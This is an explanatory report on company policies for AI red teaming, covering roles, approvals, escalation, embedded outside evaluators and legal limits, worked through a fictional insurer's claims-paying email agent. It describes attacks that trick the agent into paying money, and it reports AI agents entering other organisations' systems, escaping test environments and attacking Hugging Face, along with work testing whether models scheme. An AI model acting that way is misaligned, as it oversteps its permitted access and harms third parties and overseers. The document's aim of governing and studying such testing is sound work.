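# Company policies for AI red teaming: roles, escalation, ethics review and deviations from the test plan

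## What a red-team policy is and what it covers

AI red teaming is the practice of trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm, with its owner's permission, so that the owner can fix the problems testers find. Testers might try to get a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice, or to make an AI agent (a system that acts on its own, for instance by sending messages or moving money) harm the company that runs it. A red-team policy is the set of company-wide rules that every such test must follow. It covers who may run a test, who approves it, who must be told about a serious fault, what happens when a test departs from its plan, and which records the company keeps.

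The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to 1812, when the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security in the 1980s. Few AI researchers knew the term before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

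### Red teaming and its neighbours

US agencies define AI red teaming differently. In its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, the standards agency NIST calls it a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with the developers. *Glossary of Terms*, from the federal telecommunications agency NTIA, adds that dedicated teams usually do the work and that they use an adversary's methods. In *AI Red Teaming*, the cybersecurity agency CISA limits the term to evaluation by third parties. A company that copied CISA's wording into its policy would leave its own employees' tests outside the rules, although those tests can do the same damage.

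Wording that is too broad also causes trouble. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, objects to using the term for all AI testing, since red teaming is one phase of a larger process. Four other activities are closely related to red teaming.

Benchmark evaluation puts the same fixed questions to every model, whereas red teamers adjust their attacks as results come in. Ofcom, the British online-safety regulator, gives an example of a benchmark in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024). The industry group MLCommons released it as a trial in April 2024, with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm and an automatic grader. For a red-team test of its image tools, Snap gave outside hackers about a hundred descriptions of forbidden pictures and paid them for each weakness they found. Observers can rank models by benchmark score, but Ofcom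 found it hard to compare two red-team exercises even within one company. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that automated attack tools make the distinction between benchmarks and red teaming less clear. A policy can usefully separate the two by whether testers choose the next attack in light of the last result. If they do, the approver can't review every attack beforehand and has to set limits instead.

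Penetration testers use real attackers' tools to break into computers and networks. In one standard scenario, a tester starts inside the firewall with an ordinary employee's access and tries to gain an administrator's. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, rate the method as high-risk because it runs real attacks against working systems. AI red teamers also look for harm that involves no break-in. For example, Google's search summaries once told users that eating rocks can be healthy, without any attacker's involvement. The two activities overlap because an AI product consists of a model and the ordinary software around it. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue for merging them because attackers target whichever part is weakest. An AI red-team policy that ignores the company's existing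 security-testing rules will therefore conflict with them.

An auditor checks a system or a process against a stated requirement and need not try to break anything. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the example of a bank that compares its credit-scoring model's approval and error rates across demographic groups before launch. Auditors can examine the red-team policy the same way, by asking whether every exercise last year had an approved plan.

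Incident response begins after something has gone wrong. In July 2025, for example, xAI removed antisemitic posts that its chatbot Grok had produced after an update, and suspended the chatbot's text replies. A red-team policy uses "incident" more narrowly, to mean an event in which a test itself harms, or could have harmed, someone or something outside its permitted limits.

### Three levels of document

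Computer-security testers divide their paperwork into three levels, and the division suits AI testing too. The guide by Scarfone and colleagues describes these levels most fully. NIST published it for US federal agencies, but other organisations can choose to follow it.

The top-level document is the company-wide policy. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that it set out the requirements tests must meet, the testing method and frequency, the necessary documents, and the roles of at least those who approve tests and those who carry them out. Senior officials approve the policy. The organisation should tell both staff and outside testing firms what it contains, and review it at least once a year.

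The test plan sits below the policy and is the approved document for a single exercise. It sets, among other things, the scope (the systems, data and people the test may involve, and the actions allowed) and the stop conditions (events that halt the test at once). Scarfone and colleagues call for a plan for every test, however mild it is and whoever performs it. The plan lowers the risk of accidental damage to the company, and it protects the testers because management has agreed to what they will do.

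Rules of engagement tell individual testers what they may do. In a bulletin on the guide, NIST (2008) describes them as detailed guidelines and constraints set before the test starts. Most companies forbid anyone to attack company systems, and the rules of engagement lift that ban for particular people and a particular test. Scarfone and colleagues also suggest a one- or two-page memo that testers can show to a coworker who asks what they are doing.

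The lower two levels often merge, and the guide allows rules of engagement in place of a plan. Merging them does little harm in a small test. Dropping the top level is worse, because a team that rewrites its general rules for each exercise can also relax them each time.

AI red teams may have skipped much of this. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on the older practice of cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which testers and host agree on scope and rules. This is only weak evidence of a gap in company practice, because authors may leave out the paperwork, and an academic who tests a public model may have no host to negotiate with.

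### One exercise from request to record

In this fictional example, an insurer runs an AI agent that reads claims arriving by email, looks up the customer's cover, and can pay up to €2,000 without human approval. The head of claims is the system owner, who is accountable for the agent and for fixing the problems testers find. The insurer wants to know whether an outsider using only email could get the agent to pay money the insurer does not owe or to reveal another customer's data.

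The exercise starts when the head of claims asks to raise the payment limit to €5,000. The red-team policy sets out what to test and how often, and it requires a test before any such change. Ofcom advises a fresh assessment after every major development of a model. Without a rule, teams drift towards risks that are easy to measure, tied to compliance or in the news. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) finds this pattern in current work.

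The red-team lead then drafts the test plan with the claims and security departments. The testers will attack a copy of the agent that has made-up customers and is connected to a dummy bank account. Any sign of real money or real customers' mail is a stop condition. The policy's rules on scope and third parties apply at this point. Another firm hosts the insurer's mailbox, and Scarfone and colleagues note that the owner of an outside network must usually consent in writing.

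Approving the test plan requires decision rights, meaning the stated authority to make a given decision. Someone other than the red-team lead signs the plan. Lawyers read it first, as the same guide recommends for all intrusive tests, and an ethics reviewer considers whom the test could hurt, including the testers. A control team then supervises the work. Its members are the few people who know the whole test and can halt it.

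During testing, the rules on deviations, escalation and incidents can all apply within an hour. Suppose a tester wants to send a kind of attachment that the plan does not mention. The deviation is planned if she gets permission first, and unplanned if the control team discovers the attachment in the logs the next day. Scarfone and colleagues expect permission to come from the original signatory or the person in command, normally in writing. If the dummy account then turns out to be the real one, the insurer has an incident even if no money has moved, as other companies did when their tests reached real people and systems in the summer of 2026. The guide advises stopping until someone has dealt with the incident and approved a restart, though organisations often suspend only the work on the affected systems.

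The findings are graded next. A finding is a recorded fault or harmful behaviour with the evidence for it. Graders remove false alarms, look for causes and give each finding a severity level, which determines who must be told and how quickly. A payment of €1,900 to a stranger might get the highest level and a rude reply the lowest. The worst findings cannot wait for grading, so testers should escalate them (pass them to someone with the authority to act) as soon as they appear.

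The system owner is responsible for fixing the flaws that the red team finds. Experts told Ofcom that firms find this part difficult and sometimes skip it because they are eager to launch. Sinha and colleagues stress that many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, whereas a programmer can often close an ordinary security hole with a small change to the code. The insurer may never be able to make its agent immune to deceptive emails, but it can keep the payment limit low or have a person approve every payment to a new bank account. Some risk will remain, and the policy has to specify who may accept it.

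A retest shows whether a fix worked. Ofcom cites a 2023 exercise by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which OpenAI's and Google's chatbots produced as many false narratives as they had five months earlier, although both developers had reportedly strengthened their safeguards in between. Majumdar and colleagues also want testers to check that a fix has not created new problems, and they call red teaming without such follow-up "performative".

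The final record contains the plan, the rules of engagement, the results, the report, and the list of repairs with the outcome of the retest. The rules on storage and access matter because the record would show an attacker the insurer's weak points.

Running the attacks is less than half the work of red teaming. Ofcom estimated that a fictional exercise on a social media chatbot would take 143 person-days for a team of 12, with 43 for preparation, 55 for running the attacks, and 45 for analysis and reporting. The estimate excludes repairs.

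### What the evidence can and cannot show

Laws and published policies show what a company must do or has promised to do, but not whether the company follows through. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teamers' working lives, draws on earlier research to warn that companies may adopt AI safety policies without following them in practice. Interviews like those behind that study can reveal what testers experience, including pressures that no official document mentions, but not how common those experiences are. The procedures of older testing fields have been used for decades, but Majumdar and colleagues, who want AI teams to borrow them, concede that they may not transfer to systems whose behaviour is probabilistic.

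A red-team policy that lets a clean test settle every launch decision relies too heavily on testing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outcomes vary with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools, and a team that finds no risk has not shown that the risk is low. Part of the reason is the limited number of tries. If an agent misbehaves in 1 of every 100 tries, the chance that 1,000 independent tries turn up nothing is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean result is strong evidence of a lower rate. If it misbehaves once in a million tries, the chance of a clean result is 99.9%, and the company learns almost nothing from it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derived a formula for the boundary between these two situations and applied it to eight evaluation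 suites. The suites were adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Incident reports show how things went wrong, often in useful detail, but they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody counts the tests that went well. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but Stanford HAI cautions that it over-represents English-language media and conspicuous cases. Organisations also define and report incidents inconsistently, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) documents.

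No study seems to have compared companies that have a red-team policy with companies that have none, which would be the most useful evidence. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) comes nearest. It coded 480 publicly reported AI incidents against legal and voluntary standards. Of the incidents that the organisation detected itself, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the EU's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. The first group has only 24 incidents, and the authors warn that well-run organisations may simply be better at both detection and compliance. They also used the method of detection as one of the signs of compliance, which accounts for part of the gap.

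Two surveys cover responsible AI in general, but neither isolates red teaming. *Impact of responsible AI policies in organisations 2024* (Bett, 2025) cites a survey in which 22% of organisations credited their responsible-AI policies with fewer incidents and 17% saw no significant impact. *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential*, from the technology services vendor Infosys, links good practice to 39% lower incident costs. Stanford HAI's figures give some reason for caution about crediting policies with fewer incidents, because the share of businesses without any responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% between 2024 and 2025 while the share of organisations reporting AI incidents stayed at 8%.

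Even a direct comparison could mislead, because a company that tests more thoroughly will find and record more problems, which would make its policy look harmful. For now, any particular rule has to be justified by narrower evidence, such as a known failure that the rule would have caught or its success in an older field.

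## Who holds which role, according to laws, standards and company policies

No law or standard assigns every role in an AI red-team exercise. Most of the texts that mention roles cover the senior people who accept or refuse a risk, and leave the company to decide who plans a test, supervises it and grades the results. EU rules for testing banks assign more of these roles, but regulators wrote them for attacks on computer networks.

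### What laws and standards require

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary. Its Govern part makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk and calls for written roles and lines of communication. In the accompanying playbook, NIST warns that unclear responsibilities and chains of command make risk management less effective. The playbook's suggestions include review by legal and risk staff, named people for incident response, and a record of who holds which delegated authority. The framework also calls for regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who did not build the system. Otherwise, each company decides which role holds which authority. NIST is revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards.

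NIST's profile for generative AI, a 2024 supplement to the framework, covers red teaming in more detail. It classifies teams by their members, who may be specialists, members of the public, a mix of both, or people working with AI tools. It also recommends further analysis of the results before managers act on them, but does not specify who should do this.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, is also voluntary, although a customer can make certification a condition of a contract. It requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities and tell people about them, and it requires the company to choose impartial internal auditors. A certificate is therefore good evidence that the roles exist on paper, but only weak evidence that the right people hold them.

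Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has legally required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce that duty a year later. Companies can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have done. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, a board committee oversees how the company handles risks, and senior executives manage them. Another executive supports and monitors that work, and may not also run research, product development or any other core business that could create the risk. Internal auditors or outsiders tell the board whether the process is adequate. The chapter also requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched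 early and found nobody suitable.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or begun to train, a model with over 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how they make sure that staff follow the framework. This is mostly a duty to disclose, and the law does not require a board committee or a minimum number of outside tests. Developers must also let employees who work on these risks report dangers anonymously inside the company, and must inform officers and directors of the reports at least once a quarter.

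Only the financial-sector rules describe the people who run a test. Delegated Regulation 2025/1190, in force since July 2025, supplements the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. It binds the financial firms that supervisors select for threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real criminals and attack live systems. A control team from the firm manages the test, joined by people from the firm's suppliers where the scope requires it. The red team attacks without the knowledge of the defenders, or blue team. A test manager from the supervising authority follows the test. The largest banks must hire outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the supervisor agrees, but they need outsiders for every third test. The fictional insurer whose agent pays claims by email could fall under these rules if it is large enough and the agent supports a critical function.

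### Who decides at four AI companies

Large AI developers publish frameworks that set out who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. These documents do not cover how to run a red-team exercise, but the people they name eventually receive the worst findings. The table describes versions from 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so a policy that borrows from one should record the date of the version it used.

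| Company and document | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders | Chief executive or a person the chief executive names | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Staff who report on the model's capabilities and safeguards, with internal and outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No body named for a single release; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of a decision to proceed beforehand |
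| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Staff who test the model and draft the response | Corporate councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | No body named |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | No body named for a single release; general board oversight and internal audit apply |

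OpenAI's document is the clearest about who can overrule whom, since it allows the board to reverse a decision by the chief executive. The check on leadership is weaker below the board, because leadership appoints the advisory group and can reject its advice. Anthropic gives its safety officer a share in the decision itself. Google DeepMind lists several councils without specifying which one prevails, and Microsoft allows its executives to delegate, so an outsider would struggle to tell who made a given decision at either company.

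A red team mainly needs to know who can overrule an executive who wants to launch. The policy should name that person or committee and state who may approach them, because a board has to hear about a decision before it can reverse it.

### The people in a single exercise

The sponsor is a board member or senior executive who gets the policy approved, pays for the work and receives the most serious findings. At the insurer, the sponsor decides whether the claims agent may go live with a known weakness, so the sponsor's bonus should not depend on the launch date. The EU code bans combining risk monitoring with product development, and a company can apply the same rule when choosing a sponsor.

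The red-team lead drafts the test plan, picks the testers and argues for the findings. Sinha and colleagues write that a cyber red team argues for its findings by demonstrating a weakness and making a fair case for the risk it poses, and that the host works with the team on a remedy. The lead can choose any attack within the scope but should not approve the plan, widen the scope or close a finding. The lead also should not depend on the system owner. If the head of claims sets the lead's pay, a finding that delays the head's project may cost the lead a raise.

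Testers carry out the attacks, stay inside the scope and log what they do. Each needs the right to refuse a task and to stop their own work without asking permission. The people who built the agent make good advisers because they know where it is fragile, but if they are the only testers, they will tend to repeat the assumptions they made when building it. Testers from outside the product team still need to understand the harm they are testing for. Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting psychologists or sociologists about psychosocial harm, and chemists or virologists about the risk of AI helping with weapons.

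The system owner gives testers access and documentation. The owner should also choose how to fix each flaw, since they know the system and have to maintain it, but someone else should grade the finding and declare it closed. If an exercise also measures whether staff notice an attack, the owner can't know the dates, so a member of the control team has to arrange access instead.

The insurer's control team might include a security engineer who can disconnect the agent and a claims manager who would recognise a real customer's file. The team's lead needs enough authority to get a quick answer from any department. Nobody on the team should carry out attacks or belong to the group whose defences the test measures. A small team keeps secrets better, but one absence can leave the test unsupervised, so each member needs a deputy.

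The policy could require whoever signs the test plan to answer the ethics adviser's objections in writing first. Managers can easily ignore comments that don't require an answer, and a veto would make the adviser a second approver. The adviser should come from outside both the red team and the product team.

Legal counsel advises on permissions, contracts and liability, and should be able to block a plan that would break the law. Counsel represents the company, whose interests may differ from those of a tester who could face personal liability, so the policy should let that tester get separate advice.

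The security officer makes sure that colleagues can tell the test from a real attack. This person also runs the company's defences, and so should not grade findings about them. The privacy officer reviews what personal data the testers may see. As a data protection officer under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, this person takes no instructions on how to do the job and may not hold other duties that conflict with it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that such a conflict can arise if the officer also determines the purposes and methods of data processing. The insurer's officer can therefore advise against copying real customers' emails into the test, but should not approve the plan.

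A small company can't give every role to a different person. Letting the red-team lead also run attacks, or the sponsor sit on the control team, does little harm. Letting the lead approve the plan, or the system owner accept the risk of leaving a flaw unfixed, is much worse. A company too small to separate those roles can ask a director or an outside firm to take one of them.

### Insiders have access, outsiders have distance

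An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests a system it did not develop. Its staff have no product to launch, but they usually know much less about the system than the people who built it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to narrow this gap by letting evaluators work inside their companies.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked a platform for sharing AI models. The trouble arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures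 around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it, and an outsider can't inspect those procedures by querying the finished product. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Its point about timing still holds, because a test at the end of development can't prevent harm during development.

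Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators are meant to see that information and report their evidence and conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within preset categories of sensitive information, and it decides which passages fall into them. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio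 and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

Two METR reports show that a company's right to veto publication does not reliably predict how much the public gets to read. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block publication or cut any part. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. This is probably because the later assessors had seen much more that a competitor could use, whereas the earlier reviewers had only Anthropic's internal risk report to work from. METR was still free to share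 its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and list important evidence it could not discuss.

*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's programme with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay gives engineers time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it, but if it has no end date, it can block publication.

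The research nonprofit Transluce disclosed its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks, from early December, to review some of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the systems that Apollo's argument is about. But it will publish which requests OpenAI granted or declined, and it can take disputes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which receives the full, unredacted report. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

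Evaluators' access to staff is also disputed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the condition that Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose any refusal to confirm. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thinks employees matter because they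 tell outside evaluators what the evaluators have missed. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Having the company confirm what its employees tell evaluators is useful because an employee's casual remark may be wrong. But it also gives OpenAI advance notice of what its employees have said, so an employee with a complaint may keep quiet. A company that requires this confirmation should exempt reports of safety violations.

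Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. He also thinks Goodfire's part resembles contract work, because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. Such work can greatly improve a model, but it should not count as independent assurance when a board asks whether anyone outside the company has checked the model.

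Critics of embedding doubt that an evaluator can stay independent on these terms, even with good access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but the comparison fails on revocable authority because a bank can't remove its examiners. Anthropic planned to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

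Evaluators can depend on AI companies for access as well as money. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. But METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access to models and free use of them. An evaluator that takes no fee still can't do this work if the companies stop cooperating, and it may soften a report to avoid that. No published case shows METR doing so, and its disclosure that most of its best evidence was missing from the November report is some evidence that it doesn't.

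In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own view and judge the evaluator too. This would partly address Gyges's objections, because a company would gain less from hiring a friendly evaluator. Redaction limits this remedy. An evaluator with deeper access is likely to have better judgement, but outsiders may get to see less of the supporting evidence. Readers then have to rely on the evaluator's reputation, and Gyges's objections apply again.

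Access and independence also do not make an evaluator competent. At a conference covered by EconoTimes, Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman said that evaluators need expertise in the particular system and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Even competent reports can be ignored, and in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not influence decisions.

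Most companies will never host a team like METR's, but the insurer faces the same choices when it hires a testing firm. Its contract should specify the grounds for redaction, a final date for any delay, and the firm's right to disclose any redaction or delay. The board should receive an unredacted copy of the firm's report, so that the executives whose product is under test can't control what directors read. The insurer should not be able to end the contract because it dislikes a finding.

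### What the host and the red team owe each other

Sinha and colleagues propose paired duties, drawn from cyber red teaming, for the host organisation and the outside red team. The host defines the scope, the desired outcomes and the kinds of attacker to imitate. The red team uses its experience to help set these rules, then follows them and puts the host's goals first. The host grants reasonable legal protection in return for good-faith work within the agreed limits. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading AI providers often lack such protection.

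The remaining duties concern the disclosure of findings. The host sets a disclosure policy and lets the red team publish after a grace period, and the red team follows that policy. The two sides also agree on who handles coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means warning everyone who can fix a flaw before the public learns of it. If the host handles it, the host keeps the red team informed, and the red team follows up if it hears nothing. Sinha and colleagues illustrate the need for coordinated disclosure with a flaw that let researchers extract a model's training data. The researchers told OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

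OpenAI's terms for Transluce depart from this list. Under a grace period, results can be published once enough time has passed, but Transluce's announcement gives no date after which it may publish its results on internal-only models. A host can have good reasons to keep information about an unreleased system secret, but those reasons weaken with time, and a contract can set a date when the secrecy ends.

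Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. A host can reasonably ask for similar precautions before it gives evaluators access to its systems.

Sinha and colleagues propose these duties in a position paper and do not test whether teams with such duties find more flaws or get more of them fixed. The duties are still easy to adopt, since most need only a sentence or two in the rules of engagement.

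### Who does what at each stage

The table combines these rules for a company that runs its own exercises. Where no law or standard specifies who holds a role, the table assigns the work and its approval to different people. "Testers" includes any outside evaluators the company has hired.

| Stage | Does the work | Approves | Advises | Is informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the policy | Red-team lead | Board or sponsor | Counsel; ethics adviser; security and privacy officers | All staff and outside testers |
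| Requesting a test | System owner | Sponsor or delegate | Red-team lead | Security officer |
| Planning the test | Red-team lead | Sponsor or delegate | Counsel; ethics adviser; security and privacy officers | Control team; testers |
| Running the test | Testers | Control team lead | Red-team lead | Sponsor; system owner, unless the test is secret |
| Departing from the plan | Testers | Whoever signed the plan, or the control team lead | Counsel and ethics adviser, if the change affects their advice | Red-team lead; security officer |
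| Grading findings | Red-team lead | Control team lead | System owner; subject specialists | Sponsor; counsel |
| Fixing flaws | System owner | Sponsor, for deadlines | Red-team lead; security officer | Control team |
| Retesting and closing findings | Testers | Control team lead | System owner | Sponsor |
| Accepting the remaining risk | System owner, who makes the case | Sponsor; the board for the most severe findings | Red-team lead; counsel; ethics adviser | Internal audit; testers |
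| Publishing results | Red-team lead or outside evaluator | Sponsor for internal reports; the evaluator for its own | Counsel, on redactions | Board, which gets the full version |

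## What legal counsel must settle before testing starts

Red teamers do things that the law usually punishes, such as breaking into computers and extracting personal data. Permission makes most of this lawful, but some material is illegal to produce even with permission. When counsel review the test plan, they have to establish who has permitted the test, what testers must not produce, who may later read the results, and what any outside firm has agreed to.

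### Permission and who can give it

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. It also lets people who suffer damage or loss sue. In the UK, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers anyone who makes a computer perform a function to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Neither offence requires the intruder to damage anything. A tester may type the same commands as a criminal, but has the agreement of someone entitled to control the system. The 1990 Act contained no defence for well-meant research, although the UK's security minister said in December 2025 that the government was considering one.

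The authorisation should be in writing and name the systems, accounts, testers, dates and permitted actions. An email that says "go ahead and test the claims agent" doesn't make clear whether the test includes the mailbox and the bank connection. The signatory also needs authority over every listed system. The insurer's head of claims, for example, cannot authorise testing of the mail host's servers.

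An AI product usually runs on several other companies' systems. Large cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft publish rules that let customers attack their own rented systems but forbid some methods, such as flooding a server with traffic. Developers of AI models commonly forbid customers to get around a model's safeguards without permission. If the insurer breaks that term, the developer may suspend its account, which would also shut down the claims service if the live claims agent uses the same account. The insurer can avoid this by getting the developer's written consent and using a separate account for testing.

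A user's consent might not be enough without the platform owner's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) cites *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a federal appeals court held that a platform could revoke a third party's access even when users had given that party their passwords. Power Ventures violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter.

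### When an AI agent enters a system on its own

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a person who knowingly did this would commit a crime, but that the question is more complex when an autonomous agent does it. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) adds that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

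Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think prosecutors could use a part of the CFAA that punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. On this theory, a company disregards a known risk if it disables a capable model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to outside networks. The lawyers cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a man whose program copied itself across university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

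The weak point in this theory is that the access must be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas a company that builds a closed test environment means its model to stay inside. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that someone at the company intended the access, or that extreme carelessness amounts to intent.

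On 4 August 2026, the day after Cohen and colleagues published, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court lifted an order Amazon had obtained to bar Perplexity's AI agent from acting for shoppers on its website. The court found that "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" was the shopper and not Perplexity, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports. The law firm Shumaker notes that the court called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", but announced no general rule on whose conduct and intent count. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) also describes the holding as limited to the facts presented.

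In a red-team test, the same reasoning could mean that the tester who gave the agent its task counts as the person who accessed the system. But the shoppers wanted the agent to visit Amazon, while a tester whose agent escapes did not want it to visit any outside system. The ruling therefore does not settle the legal position of an escaped agent.

Most companies should worry more about civil claims. Legal experts told the Independent Tribune (*When AI goes rogue*) that lawsuits would most likely rest on negligence, meaning a failure to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Negligence does not require intent, and each new incident makes the next one easier to foresee. After the summer of 2026, a company will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent leaving its test environment.

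Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues advise companies that test with reduced safeguards to record the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved the decision. They think such a record can be an effective defence against a claim of recklessness. A record containing a warning that nobody acted on would instead support that claim.

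### Material that is unlawful even in a test

A tester who gets the insurer's agent to reveal a customer's medical history has found a serious flaw but has also copied that history into the test log. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to the log, so the insurer needs a legal basis for holding the data, must keep no more than the test requires, and has to meet stricter conditions for health information. Testing with made-up customer records avoids most of this problem, though a model may still reproduce real people's details from its training data. The test plan can require testers to stop at the first proof of a leak and to mask names in the report.

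The US Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design regardless of who creates it, so a model's answer could in principle be restricted as soon as the model produces it. A tester without security clearance can't tell whether the answer is correct, and a cleared expert can't confirm it in an ordinary office. Anthropic dealt with this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, whose experts can lawfully judge such answers.

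US export rules treat the release of controlled technical information to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so a red team of mixed nationality could violate the rules without sending anything abroad. The rules generally exempt published information, but it is less certain how they apply to a model that combines published facts into something new.

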